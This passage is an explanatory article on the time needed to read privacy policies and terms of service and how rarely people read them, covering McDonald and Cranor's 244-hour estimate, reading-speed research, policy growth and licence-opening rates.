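# How long privacy policies and terms of service take to read, and how little of them people read

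## Why people are asked to read terms, and how reading is measured

A person who signs up for an online service usually accepts a privacy policy and terms of service. The privacy policy states what personal data the company collects and what it does with that data. The terms of service are the contract for using the product or site. Software licence agreements are the equivalent for software. Hardly anyone reads these documents from start to finish, and for about two decades researchers have tried to measure how long that would take and how much people actually read.

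ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes, had a fairly typical sign-up process in January 2020. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described it in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). After picking a plan, Katherine Chabolla typed her email address on one screen, her name on the next and her payment details on the last. Each screen had a line of small grey type stating that the user agreed to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy, with blue links to both. She could finish without clicking either link. The second paragraph of the terms required users to give up the right to join a class action and to take any dispute to private arbitration instead of court.

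Once a contract exists, the law treats the user as having read all of it. Lawyers call this the "duty to read". Consumers are bound by the written terms whether or not they read them, but companies have no general duty to write terms that people can read, according to The Conversation's *Research shows most online consumer contracts are incomprehensible, but still legally binding*. *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (Benoliel and Becher, 2019) tested the readability of the sign-up contracts of 500 popular US websites and found the average one about as hard to read as an academic journal article.

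The law requires notice and some act of agreement. Notice can be "constructive", meaning that a reasonably careful user would have seen the link even if this one did not. Two of the three judges thought ClassPass had failed to meet these requirements because the notice on the email screen was too inconspicuous and nothing Chabolla clicked on the later screens clearly signalled agreement. The third judge saw three conspicuous notices and three acts of assent. Neither view depended on her having read the terms. Courts still disagree about which screens are good enough. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a newer suit against ClassPass over credits that customers could not redeem, in which the judge applied a less strict standard than the appeals court had seemed to require.

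Companies usually get users' agreement through a clickwrap, a button or box for agreeing to a document that is usually linked nearby. Courts use the word more narrowly, for a pop-up that presents the terms and a box to tick. They call ClassPass's arrangement a "sign-in wrap". They use "scrollwrap" for sites that make the user scroll through the whole text, and "browsewrap" for sites that treat browsing alone as acceptance, which courts mostly refuse to enforce. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) uses the broad sense of clickwrap, with the sign-up buttons of TikTok, Pinterest and Instagram as examples. The broad sense is more useful for studying behaviour, because it covers any design that lets a person agree without opening the document.

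A privacy policy is often not part of the contract. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, for example, a person forms a contract by accepting the terms or by using ChatGPT. The terms do not include the privacy policy, but OpenAI calls it "an important document that you should read".

### Notice and choice

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, long relied on an approach it calls notice and choice, in which companies disclose what they do with personal data and people read the disclosures and choose accordingly. McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) describes how, in the late 1990s, the commission worried that early legislation would stifle a young internet, so it pressed companies to publish policies voluntarily. A survey it commissioned in 1998 had found that 92% of US commercial websites collected some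 personal data and only 14% gave comprehensive notice of what they did with it. Companies did not strictly have to post a policy, but the FTC could pursue those that posted one and then broke it.

The economic argument for asking people to read privacy policies is that a company knows what it does with an email address and the customer does not, much as the seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad won't pay full price for a good one. A privacy policy lets customers check before they hand over the address, and if enough of them check, companies have a reason to compete on privacy. But this depends on customers reading the policies. McDonald and Cranor also point out that comparison shopping makes sense for a book that several shops sell but very little sense for Wikipedia, which has no direct substitute. They estimate that reading the policy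 of every site visited would take a person 244 hours a year.

Regulators lost faith in the model fairly early. Anthony, a former FTC commissioner, wrote that companies had responded to the call for self-regulation with long, complicated policies that left consumers not much better off than before. The FTC's preliminary staff report *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change* (2010) concluded that the model had produced "long, incomprehensible privacy policies that consumers typically do not read". Four years later, President Obama's science advisers remarked that only in "some fantasy world" do users read the notices and understand them. *The Nutrition Label Approach to Privacy Policies* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2016) quotes that remark and also describes what happened when the antivirus maker AVG published a one-page policy in plain language. People could see what the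 company did with their data, and AVG faced a backlash for practices that were largely standard in its industry, which probably discouraged other companies from doing the same.

*In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* (2017) argues that regulators, journalists, researchers and advocates also read privacy policies, and that shortening them serves the audience least likely to read them anyway. This seems right as far as it goes. A journalist who finds something alarming in a policy may do more for the public than a thousand ordinary readers. But individual consent is no better informed, because the person clicking "agree" still hasn't learned what the journalist knows.

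### How fast people read

Converting a document's length into reading time requires a reading speed, and the convention in this field is 250 words per minute. McDonald and Cranor used it, as did Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch in their earlier work, citing a 1965 study by the eye-movement researcher S. E. Taylor. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) revisits that study. Taylor photographed the eye movements of more than 12,000 readers, from first grade to college. Students in the last year of secondary school read 250 words per minute, and college students read 280. Each group read texts matched to its level, probably about 100 words long, so 250 is a rather high estimate for an adult reading several pages of legal prose.

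Brysbaert's estimate comes from a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch give 17,887, the figure from the preprint, which Warren (2019) reported on in *Most comprehensive review to date…*.) The average for silent reading of English non-fiction was 238 words per minute, close to the older convention of 250, and most adults fell between 175 and 300. A 2,500-word policy takes 10 minutes at 250 words per minute, ten and a half at 238, and about 8 to 14 across the range for most adults.

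Those numbers describe people who do well at this sort of thing. Most participants were university students, and one of the studies, which also tested people from outside the university, got 218 words per minute from them against 248 from the students. Older adults and people reading in a second language are slower. Long words slow everyone down, and Brysbaert offers a correction for English:

expected speed = 238 × 4.6 ÷ average word length in letters

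This correction gives about 203 words per minute for text that averages 5.4 letters a word. Readers in an experiment with passages of that kind read 182 words per minute, so the correction may be too small for hard text.

Reading can take longer outside the laboratory. Brysbaert cites an experiment in which students read a textbook chapter either under observation in a laboratory or at home, where they recorded their own times. The laboratory group took 34 minutes and the home group 69, with no difference in comprehension. Presumably the students at home took longer because they drifted off or stopped to answer messages, not because they read each sentence at half speed.

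All of this concerns reading word for word, but people also skim a text for the gist or scan it for one fact, such as whether a site will sell their email address. An older theory, by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, treated these as distinct activities, with speeds of 300 words per minute for ordinary reading, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning for a particular word. Brysbaert found good evidence only for the difference between reading and scanning. When people scan, their eyes make longer jumps and shorter stops, and they seem to check the shapes of words more than their meaning. Skimming may just be scanning until a passage looks interesting and then reading it normally. If so, skimmers take in only the passages that catch their interest. The Association for Psychological Science's *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, on a review of speed-reading research, comes to the compatible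 view that training can improve skimming for a general understanding, but that there is no easy way to read faster without losing comprehension.

Someone with a single concern has no reason to read a whole privacy policy and can search it instead. McDonald and Cranor timed people who had to find a company's street address in a policy. They call this skimming, though it is closer to searching. A table of contents and informative headings make searching easier, but *Messy Contracts* (Benoliel and Becher, 2024) examined the sign-up contracts of the 100 most popular websites and found that companies routinely leave them out.

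### Six measures of reading

The simplest way to find out whether people read the terms is to ask them, but their answers can be unreliable. *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a review by the Behavioural Insights Team for the British government, cites surveys in which anywhere from 1% to 65% of users said they read such documents. Some of that spread probably comes from the wording of the questions. People also like to look responsible, and few can remember what they skipped years ago. The review describes an experiment with nearly 10,000 participants in which 9.4% opened the terms when they were behind a link. When scrolling through the text was the default, 77.9% said they had at least scanned it. The experimenters logged the first figure, but the second is self-reported, as the review warns, so the gap between them doesn't show how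 much displaying the text increases reading.

Researchers can measure the opening rate, the share of visitors or users who open the document at all, from server logs alone, without relying on people's memory or honesty. But it doesn't show what people do after they click, so a person who opens a policy and closes it at once counts the same as one who studies it for half an hour. The measure also doesn't work where a site displays the full text without a link. Where there is a link, the opening rate is an upper limit on the share who read the document on that occasion, since people who never opened it can't have read it.

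Time on page records how long the document stayed on a person's screen, whether or not anyone was reading it. Participants in online studies sometimes leave in the middle of a task. McDonald and Cranor removed 44 of their 212 participants as outliers, giving the example of five hours spent on tasks that normally took twenty minutes. Shorter absences, such as a four-minute phone call during a twelve-minute session, are harder to spot. Since a few long absences can raise the average considerably, the median is usually safer to use.

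Eye tracking measures reading more directly. A camera follows the gaze and records fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot, which researchers take as a sign that the person is processing the text there. The eye takes in text while it is still, typically for 200 to 250 milliseconds at a time, and sees only seven or eight letters clearly, so a paragraph with no fixations is almost certainly unread. Fixations are weaker evidence that a paragraph was read. In one experiment that Brysbaert cites, researchers interrupted people reading difficult texts and asked about the sentence just before; 42% of the time, their thoughts had been elsewhere. Eye tracking also requires equipment, and participants normally know they are being watched.

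Researchers can also plant an absurd or alarming clause, such as one that signs away the user's first-born child, and measure the share of people who notice it, called the detection rate. A planted clause tests only one spot in the document, so a person can read nine-tenths of the text and miss it, or skim and happen to land on it. The detection rate depends on where the clause appears and how outlandish it is. Researchers also can't assume that everyone who clicked "agree" failed to notice the clause, because some people may well have seen it, taken it for a joke or for something no court would enforce, and carried on.

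Comprehension questions test what people understood, which is arguably the purpose of notice and choice. But people can answer correctly without having read the document, by guessing (one time in four, with four options), knowing roughly what such policies contain, or searching the text for the answer if it is still on the screen. People can also read every word and fail because the document is too hard; the Behavioural Insights Team cites research in which even college students understood privacy policies poorly. The questions also change how people read. In Brysbaert's collection, the 18 studies without questions had an average speed of 265 words per minute, against 238 overall, and students in another study slowed to 93 words per minute when they expected to answer questions without the text in front of them.

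### Coverage

Time on page becomes more informative next to the length of the document. Coverage is the largest share of a text that a person could have read in the time spent:

coverage = time on page × reading speed ÷ length of the text

Suppose someone keeps a 2,500-word policy open for 60 seconds. At 250 words per minute, they would have time to read 250 words, or 10% of the policy. Brysbaert's range of reading speeds gives 7% to 12%, so most of the policy went unread at any speed in that range.

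The 10% is an upper limit for a reader of that speed, because time on page includes time spent waiting for the page to load, scrolling, looking for the button and looking away from the screen. The limit applies only to word-for-word reading. A person searching for one fact might find it within the minute, and coverage doesn't measure whether the 250 words were the important ones. Low coverage is also much stronger evidence that someone didn't read a policy than high coverage is that they did. Someone who opens the same policy and leaves to make coffee for ten minutes has a coverage of 100%.

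## The estimate that reading every privacy policy would take 244 hours a year

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor used document length and reading speed to estimate that a person would need 244 hours to read the privacy policy of every website they visit in a year, once each. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, reports that McDonald, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Cranor what would happen if everybody read all the policies, and Cranor told her not to be ridiculous. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) still cites the 244-hour figure. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025) gives "at least 181 hours per year" as a current figure, but this is the lower end of the same 2008 estimate.

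### How the estimate works

The calculation for the whole country is a single multiplication:

national reading time = internet users × time to read one policy × sites visited per year

McDonald and Cranor call the formula's middle term the "average national reading rate", but the multiplication only works if the term means minutes per policy. Leaving the number of internet users out of the formula gives the time for one person.

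"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" bases its time per policy on the word counts of policies from 75 popular websites, chosen from a list of the sites that AOL's search users clicked on most in October 2005. The policies ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words per minute. For a short and a long policy, the paper uses 2,071 and 3,112 words. It calls these the first and third quartiles, but they are actually the average lengths of the policies below and above the median.

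They then combined these lengths with low, middle and high estimates of the number of sites.

| Estimate | Words per policy | Minutes per policy | Sites per year | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2,071 | 8 | 1,354 | 181 |
| Middle | 2,514 | 10 | 1,462 | 244 |
| Upper | 3,112 | 12 | 1,518 | 304 |

In the middle row, reading 1,462 policies at 10 minutes each takes 14,620 minutes, or 244 hours, a year. That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day on the internet. For 221 million American internet users, the total is about 54 billion hours a year. By comparison, American taxpayers spent 3.4 billion hours on their federal income taxes in 2000.

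The range from 181 to 304 hours understates the estimate's uncertainty. The number of sites is by far the least certain input, but the highest count used is only 12% above the lowest. About four-fifths of the spread comes from the length of the policies.

### What the time is worth

McDonald and Cranor put a dollar value on this reading time to compare it with the money companies make from personal data. Drawing on studies of how people value their time, they valued an hour at home at a quarter of the average wage. They valued an hour at work at twice the wage, because an employee costs a company roughly double their take-home pay. The average hourly wage in March 2008 was $17.93, which makes an hour of reading worth $4.48 at home and $35.86 at work. In the middle estimate, a person spends $743 worth of time a year reading 995 policies at home and $2,791 worth reading 467 at work. The total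 is $3,534 a year for each person and $781 billion for the United States. Online advertising in the country was worth about $21 billion in 2007, though McDonald and Cranor concede that this figure understates the sales that advertising produces.

Nearly four-fifths of the $781 billion comes from reading at work. McDonald and Cranor multiplied the individual cost by all 221 million internet users, as if each had a job and browsed dozens of sites a month at work. Many were presumably students, retired people or workers without a computer, so the national cost is probably a good deal too high even if the individual cost is right.

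Techdirt's *To Read All Of The Privacy Policies You Encounter* (2012) raises another objection, that the dollar figures assume a constant return on time. A person who skips a ten-minute policy doesn't necessarily do anything worth ten minutes' pay instead. The criticism is fair, and the $781 billion is best read as "far more than anyone would pay". The post also calls the time estimates "completely valid", which is too generous.

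The hours are also inconsistent. McDonald and Cranor's table of annual reading times has 244 as the middle estimate, but their conclusion gives "approximately 201 hours a year", worth $3,534. The $3,534 belongs with the 244 hours. At ten minutes a policy, 201 hours would mean about 1,200 sites, which matches none of their site counts. The 201 figure may be left over from an earlier version.

### Reading a policy and finding something out from it

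The ten minutes cover only reading the text. McDonald and Cranor also ran an online test of how long people take to find information in a policy. After excluding outliers, they had 168 participants, who each saw one of six policies. One policy was 928 words long, one was 6,329 and four were roughly 2,500. Participants had to answer five multiple-choice questions using the policy, such as whether the site used cookies and whether the company could put them on a marketing list.

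The opening question asked for the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines. The median time to answer it was between four and eight minutes, depending on the policy, and the medians averaged 6.3 minutes. At 1,462 sites a year, that comes to 154 hours, which is McDonald and Cranor's estimate for people who skim. Anyone who went straight to the bottom would have found the address in seconds, so most participants presumably looked through the text on the way down. They typically spent a third to half of their total time on this question, probably in part because they were still getting used to the document.

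Participants took a median of 18 to 26 minutes to answer all five questions. For three of the policies near 2,500 words, the medians were 23 to 24 minutes, more than twice the calculated reading time. That is little more than 100 words per minute, not far above the 93 words per minute that Brysbaert reports for people who expected to answer questions without the text in front of them.

Participants spent some of the extra time reading the questions and searching for the relevant passages, and the times probably include some short breaks. McDonald and Cranor had a good reason not to base their annual figure on the longer times, since they could have made it as high as they liked by adding questions. Still, a person who reads a policy usually wants to know several things about it, and ten minutes looks like a minimum for that. At 23.5 minutes a policy, reading the policies of 1,462 sites would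 take more than 570 hours a year.

The time people took to answer the five questions varied much less than the length of the policies. The longest policy had almost seven times as many words as the shortest, but the highest median time was less than one and a half times the lowest. Finding a passage and working out what it means takes time even in a short document, so halving a policy's length won't halve the effort of using it.

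The researchers had run an earlier version of the test with 93 people, all on the 928-word policy, and got a much lower figure of about six minutes. They later decided this was too low, because they had treated the first question as training and left out the time spent on it. Individual times in that version ranged from under a minute to 42 minutes, according to Out-Law News, which reported on a draft of the paper.

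### How many sites a person visits

McDonald and Cranor knew of no study of how many different websites people visit in a year, so they used March 2008 figures from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. In that month American users visited an average of 119 different sites at home and 66 at work. Multiplying these figures by twelve would count a site like Google twelve times, so they had to correct for repeat visits.

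"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" estimates how many different sites a person visits in a year from Nielsen's weekly and monthly figures. The weekly figures were 40 sites at home and 25 at work. Without repeats, four weeks would total 160 sites at home and 100 at work, but the monthly figures were 119 and 66, or 74% and 66% of those totals. To account for repeats over a year, the paper multiplies twelve months of sites by the same percentages.

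McDonald and Cranor took percentages that describe the overlap between four weeks of browsing and applied them to the overlap between twelve months. They admit that the factor may not scale over a full year, and it's hard to tell whether this makes the estimate too high or too low. Suppose someone visits 14 favourite sites every week and comes across 26 new ones. That gives 40 sites in one week and 118 in four, which fits the home figures well. Over 52 weeks it gives 14 + (52 × 26) = 1,366 sites at home alone, well above the 995 in the middle estimate. But the 26 won't always be new. People go back to an airline's site every summer and a tax site every spring, and the more sites they have already seen, the fewer of next week's will be new. That could make the total much lower.

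Combining the home and work figures caused a bigger problem. Nielsen's overall average for the month was only 105 sites per person, which is lower than its average for home use alone, presumably because the averages cover different groups of people. McDonald and Cranor treated 105 as the number of sites people visit only at home, which left 14 that they visit in both places and 52 that they visit only at work. Those add up to 171 sites a month, 63% more than Nielsen's overall average. Using 105 sites a month instead, with the same correction for repeats, the annual count would be about 900 sites, and reading their policies would take about 150 hours.

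An earlier draft showed this uncertainty much more openly. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported its range as 119 to 2,220 sites a year, or 16 to 444 hours of reading. Both site counts are easy to reconstruct. The lower one assumes that people visit the same 119 sites every month, and the upper one, (119 + 66) × 12, assumes that no site is ever repeated. Neither assumption is realistic, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on the number of sites. The abstract of the final paper still mentions "a lower bound of 119 sites", although the lowest number in its tables is 1,354.

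McDonald and Cranor had one independent check, a 2008 study that followed 25 people for an average of 105 days and counted 390 different sites per person. They concluded from it that their own estimate might be conservative, but they compared it with 112 sites a month, which is only the home part of their estimate. If the 25 people had kept finding new sites at the same rate, they would have reached about 1,360 in a year, and the real number would be lower because people return to sites they have already visited. The participants were also acquaintances of the researchers, and McDonald and Cranor thought they probably visited more sites than most people. So 1,462 sites a year looks high for an average American in 2008.

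McDonald and Cranor also assume that each of those sites has its own policy, but many sites have none. In *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) collected 5.2 million archived homepages, mostly of sites that had at some point been among the 100,000 most popular. Their software found no privacy policy link on 44.7% of the pages, and when they checked 100 of these by hand, only four had a link that it had missed. Some of the pages date from the 1990s, when policies were rarer, so the share without a link may well be lower for 2008. McDonald and Cranor point out that some other sites belong to the same company and share a policy. The estimate could also be too low, because they assume that people read each policy once and never compare sites. Comparison shopping of the kind the FTC had in mind could roughly double the time.

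### Where "76 work days" came from

The estimate also circulates as "76 work days", which is wrong. At eight hours a day, 244 hours is about 30 working days. Seventy-six working days would be 608 hours, which would mean spending 25 minutes on each policy instead of ten.

The 76-day figure goes back to a March 2012 article in The Atlantic by Alexis Madrigal. Its headline, preserved in Stanford CIS's *Reading the Privacy Policies You Encounter in a Year*, included the figure. The blog post *User consent to privacy policies is a fiction* (2012) quotes the key passage, in which Madrigal starts from the right inputs, ten minutes a policy and 1,462 sites, and goes straight to "25 days out of the year", or 76 eight-hour days.

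The most likely explanation is a mistake in converting minutes to hours. Ten minutes times 1,462 is 14,620 minutes, or 244 hours. Dividing by 24 instead of 60 gives 609 hours, which is 25.4 full days or 76.1 working days, the two numbers in the article. This is a reconstruction from the published figures, since the passage shows no working, but it is hard to think of another mistake that would produce both. The national total in the same passage, 53.8 billion hours, is correct and comes to about 243 hours for each of 221 million people.

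The 76 days did not come from the skimming test, in which people took 23 to 24 minutes over a typical policy. Madrigal used ten minutes a policy, so the closeness of the two numbers is a coincidence. Time's *You'd Need 76 Work Days to Read All Your Privacy Policies* encourages the mistake by saying that the researchers took the word count and then "added another factor", how long people needed to understand what they read. The reading estimate uses only the word count and the reading speed of 250 words per minute.

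Other journalists reported the estimate correctly. ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies* covered the same Atlantic article and gave 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. NPR (2012) gave about 250 hours, or 30 working days, and interviewed Cranor, who spoke of 200 to 250 hours, "about a month of time at work each year". But the incorrect figure of 76 work days persisted. A blog post by New Zealand's privacy regulator, Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *have you read your privacy policies*, presents 244 hours as the estimate from 2008 and 76 work days as a more recent one, so a reader would conclude that the burden had more than doubled in four years.

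### How policies have grown since 2008

Policies have become longer, though not that quickly. Amos and colleagues analysed about 910,000 archived policies from 108,499 websites and found that the median length rose from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. This is an increase of 74%, although they call it a doubling. Lengths varied widely, and 5% of policies had 248 words or fewer while 5% had 3,404 or more.

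*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) followed a smaller group of 2,181 sites, most of them popular, from 1996 to 2021. The mean length of their policies rose from 1,146 words in 2000 to 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. Microsoft's policy was the longest in 2021 and would have taken two and a half hours to read.

Privacy laws caused part of this growth. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to disclose specific details of how they use personal data. Policies that mention the GDPR grew by an average of 928 words between March and June of that year, while the others grew by 159. When a Californian privacy law came into force in 2020, policies that mention it gained 1,104 words in six months, while the rest became slightly shorter. Wagner suspects that companies copied legalistic language from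 the laws to be on the safe side.

Wagner then put the new lengths into McDonald and Cranor's calculation and got 190 hours for 2008 and more than 400 for 2021. The 2008 figure is below 244, probably because it covers 996 sites instead of 75. The 2021 figure is a useful measure of how policies have grown, but it doesn't estimate what a person would have had to read in 2021, because it uses the 2008 count of 1,462 sites. People's browsing had surely changed in thirteen years, and that count was doubtful even for 2008.

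Two other studies give very different averages. For *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018), Libert scanned a million popular websites in October 2017 and extracted the policies of 207,000 of them. NordVPN's *Nine hours to read the privacy policies* (2023) covers only the 20 most visited sites in each of 19 countries. NordVPN sells privacy software, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but anyone could check the word counts.

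| Source | Websites | Year | Average words | Minutes at 250 words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Cranor | 75 popular sites | 2008 | 2,514 (median) | 10 |
| Libert | 207,000 sites | 2017 | 1,404 (mean) | 6 |
| Amos and colleagues | Broad sample of sites | 2019 | 1,522 (median) | 6 |
| Wagner | Mostly popular sites | 2021 | 4,191 (mean) | 17 |
| NordVPN | Top 20 in the US | 2023 | 6,938 (mean) | 28 |

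Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of websites, because popular sites have longer policies. In Amos and colleagues' data, the median policy among the top 1,000 sites in 2018 was 3,303 words, more than twice the median for all sites in 2019. Libert suggests that big companies have teams of lawyers who write their own detailed policies, while small sites can't afford such teams.

A few very long policies also pull the mean above the median. Facebook and Instagram share a policy of 19,434 words, which makes up 28% of the words in NordVPN's US sample if it was counted once for each site. Estimates also depend on the software that collects the policies. For March 2019, Wagner found a mean of 3,599 words, while the data of Amos and colleagues gave 2,178. Besides the difference in the sites' popularity, Wagner notes that some sites show only a summary at first, and that the newer study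 did more to follow links to the full text.

A person's total reading time should be estimated from the mean policy length across the sites they visit, which include a few giants and many small shops, forums and local newspapers. None of these samples gives exactly that average. McDonald and Cranor applied the length of policies on popular sites to all 1,462 sites, which made their result too high. NordVPN did the same with even longer policies, multiplying the average for the top 20 sites by the 96 sites that people typically visit in a month, and got 46.6 hours a month. At Libert's average of 1,404 words, reading the policies of 1,462 sites would take about 137 hours a year, and 900 sites about 84. These totals are much lower than 244 hours, but still far more than anyone would spend.

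### The policies of companies that users never chose

Libert was mainly interested in the other companies that collect data when someone opens a web page. Most pages load code from advertising networks and similar trackers, each with its own privacy policy. Libert found that the policies of 25 of the most common trackers averaged 3,882 words, nearly three times as long as the websites' own policies. Adding the trackers' policies to the site's own raised the average reading time from 5.6 minutes to 84.7 minutes per site.

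Libert acknowledges that the 84.7 minutes applies only to the first site a person visits. Google's trackers were on more than 80% of the pages, but a person would need to read Google's policy only once. Reading all 25 policies once would take about six and a half hours, a quarter of it for Microsoft's alone. That adds little to a year's total, so multiplying 84.7 minutes by 1,462 sites would greatly overstate the reading time.

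Websites named the company receiving the data in only 14.8% of the cases that Libert audited, so even someone who read every site's policy would usually not find out which other policies applied to them.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly counted words in the policies of particular kinds of companies. For policies in general, *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, lists averages of 1,522, 1,871, 2,500 and 3,057 words from earlier work. The lowest is the 2019 median from Amos and colleagues.

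The largest US banks publish much more privacy policy text than the typical bank. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) added up the words in all of each bank's privacy policies, since nearly half the banks have more than one. The median total was 769 words across all banks and 4,017 among the largest. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) examined 91 online shops, most of which had policies in both Arabic and English. Their policies averaged 1,943 words and ranged from 19 to 11,761. Some links led to something other than a privacy policy, such as a returns policy or a note that the privacy information was "being updated".

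Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of the privacy policies of nine companies that offer chatbots and similar services, up to August 2025. The mean length was 3,346 words, or about 13 minutes of reading. OpenAI's policies averaged 2,797 words, Anthropic's 3,768 and xAI's 5,646. Tao and colleagues calculate that the overall mean is 53.6% above that of general software, but their comparison figure of 2,178 words is from March 2019 and covers a great many small websites. The AI companies' policies are about a fifth shorter than those in Wagner's sample of mostly popular sites, which averaged 4,191 words in 2021. Their length may have less to do with AI than with the size of the companies.

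Many AI companies also put details, such as how they use conversations to train their models, in documents separate from the main policy. Tao and colleagues counted 24 help articles about privacy on Anthropic's site alone, none of which are included in the 3,768-word count.

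## What website logs show about who opens the terms

The best-known study of how often people open online terms looked at software licence agreements. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

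The browsing records came from a market-research company whose panel of 92,411 American households had agreed to install a program that logged every page they visited and how long they stayed. An earlier version of the paper, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), has the most detailed figures, for 45,091 households and 66 companies in January 2007. Fifty-six companies sold software and ten gave it away. The researchers collected the addresses of the licences on these sites and counted a licence as opened if it stayed on the screen for at least one second. This generous threshold includes people who clicked the wrong link and quickly left.

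Shoppers were harder to identify, because people also visit software companies' sites to find a manual or get help with a program they already own. Bakos and colleagues tried three definitions of a shopper: someone who viewed at least two pages, someone who viewed at least five, and someone who started to check out. They also counted visits in two ways, treating each browsing session separately or combining everything a person did on one company's site during the month. The table gives the results for the 56 companies that sold software.

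| Definition of a shopper | Sessions | Sessions with licence opened | Monthly visits | Monthly visits with licence opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed at least two pages | 120,545 | 55 (0.05%) | 63,272 | 53 (0.08%) |
| Viewed at least five pages | 67,769 | 50 (0.07%) | 40,697 | 49 (0.12%) |
| Started to check out | 5,509 | 5 (0.09%) | 3,534 | 6 (0.17%) |

"One or two in 1,000" is the upper end of these results. On the loosest definition, people opened the licence in about one session in 2,200. The highest rate, 0.17%, is based on only six people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.37%, which is still less than one in 250.

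People who opened a licence kept it on the screen for a median of 29 seconds. The licences averaged 2,277 words, so at 250 words per minute they could have read at most about 5% of an average licence in that time.

The sample left out companies that made buyers agree to the licence at checkout, so these shoppers had to go looking for it. Some may have waited to read it during installation. People who let a company log all their browsing may also care less about fine print than most. None of this seems likely to have lowered the share of shoppers who opened the licence from one in ten to one in 1,000.

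The few who looked seem to have had some sense of when it was worthwhile. They opened the licences of free software more often, in 0.14% of sessions, perhaps because they suspected a catch. They were also more likely to open the licences of companies with low revenue. But they were more likely to open those of publicly traded companies too, which doesn't fit the idea that people skip the terms of companies they know.

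### Whether a few readers can protect everyone else

Low readership does not necessarily harm consumers. According to the informed-minority hypothesis, a few careful buyers can lead sellers to treat all buyers fairly. The economists Salop and Stiglitz made the argument about prices in 1977, and Schwartz and Wilde extended it to contract terms in 1979.

Suppose a software company is considering dropping free support from its licence. It would save money on every customer but lose those who read the licence and go elsewhere. If it can't tell which customers read the licence, it has to offer everyone the same terms, and if enough of them read it, the company keeps the support. Customers who don't read the licence then benefit from those who do. The argument holds only if the market is competitive and readers want roughly what other buyers want. Lawyers have often used it to oppose regulation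 of standard contracts, and in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) a federal appeals judge reasoned that competition among sellers protects consumers, so courts need not rewrite the terms.

How many readers are enough depends on what the better terms cost. Bakos and colleagues built a model of the seller's choice, and its simplest case needs only a little algebra. Let *p* be the price, *s* the extra cost per sale of offering good terms, and *m* the share of buyers who would read bad terms and leave. Ignoring other costs, good terms earn *p* − *s* per potential sale and bad terms earn *p* × (1 − *m*). Good terms therefore pay when

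*m* ≥ *s* ÷ *p*

To estimate the cost of good terms, Bakos and colleagues used maintenance and support, which companies typically sold for 25 to 30% of the product's price per year. They assumed that providing it costs the seller about 20% of the price. At least 20% of buyers would then have to read the licence and refuse to buy without that term. Schwartz and Wilde's example required between a fifth and a third of buyers to do so. The observed share was around 0.1%, about 200 times smaller than the 20% needed.

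By the same formula, if 0.17% of buyers read the licence and all of them would leave over a bad term, a seller would keep a good term only if it cost less than 0.17% of the price. The median price of the companies' main products was about $64, so that comes to 11 cents.

Bakos and colleagues concede that a buyer-friendly clause on settling disputes might cost a seller only 0.1% of the price, but they doubt that any company would change its terms to keep one customer in 1,000. They are probably right, since a company could hardly notice that loss, let alone trace it to a clause.

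Bakos and colleagues found little evidence for one possible defence of the market, that buyers learn about terms from other websites without opening the terms themselves. They looked for visits to 25 popular sites that might discuss licences, such as Consumer Reports and Ars Technica. In 148,552 sessions, they found three people who had reached anything about licence terms. Two had downloaded a program that scans licences for problems, and the third had looked at a mock licence.

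Reputation is a better reply, because it can restrain sellers even when very few people read the terms. In February 2009 a consumer site noticed that Facebook had changed its terms to users' disadvantage. Major news outlets picked up the story, and Facebook backed down. But the press has little interest in the licences of hundreds of obscure software companies. Some indirect evidence suggests that something still restrains sellers. An earlier study by Marotta-Wurgler of 647 software licences found that almost all were harsher on buyers than the law's default rules, but not all were as harsh as the law allows.

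Schwartz himself later accepted that virtually nobody reads contracts. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz (2014) argue that people still know a good deal about what they are agreeing to, from experience, friends and other sources. Buyers of new cars, for example, know that the warranty will run out. Ayres and Schwartz asked Facebook users what they expected its terms to contain. The users were right about many of the provisions but expected a few to be more favourable than they were. Ayres and Schwartz propose putting only such unexpected, unfavourable terms in a standard warning box, and refusing to enforce any that the company leaves out of the box. This is a more promising defence than the informed minority, though it depends on how accurate people's expectations are for products less familiar than Facebook.

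### Making the licence easier to find

The American Law Institute, an influential body of US lawyers and judges, took the view in 2009 that people might read more if companies stopped hiding the terms. It recommended that companies selling software online show the licence in a scroll box beside an "I agree" button.

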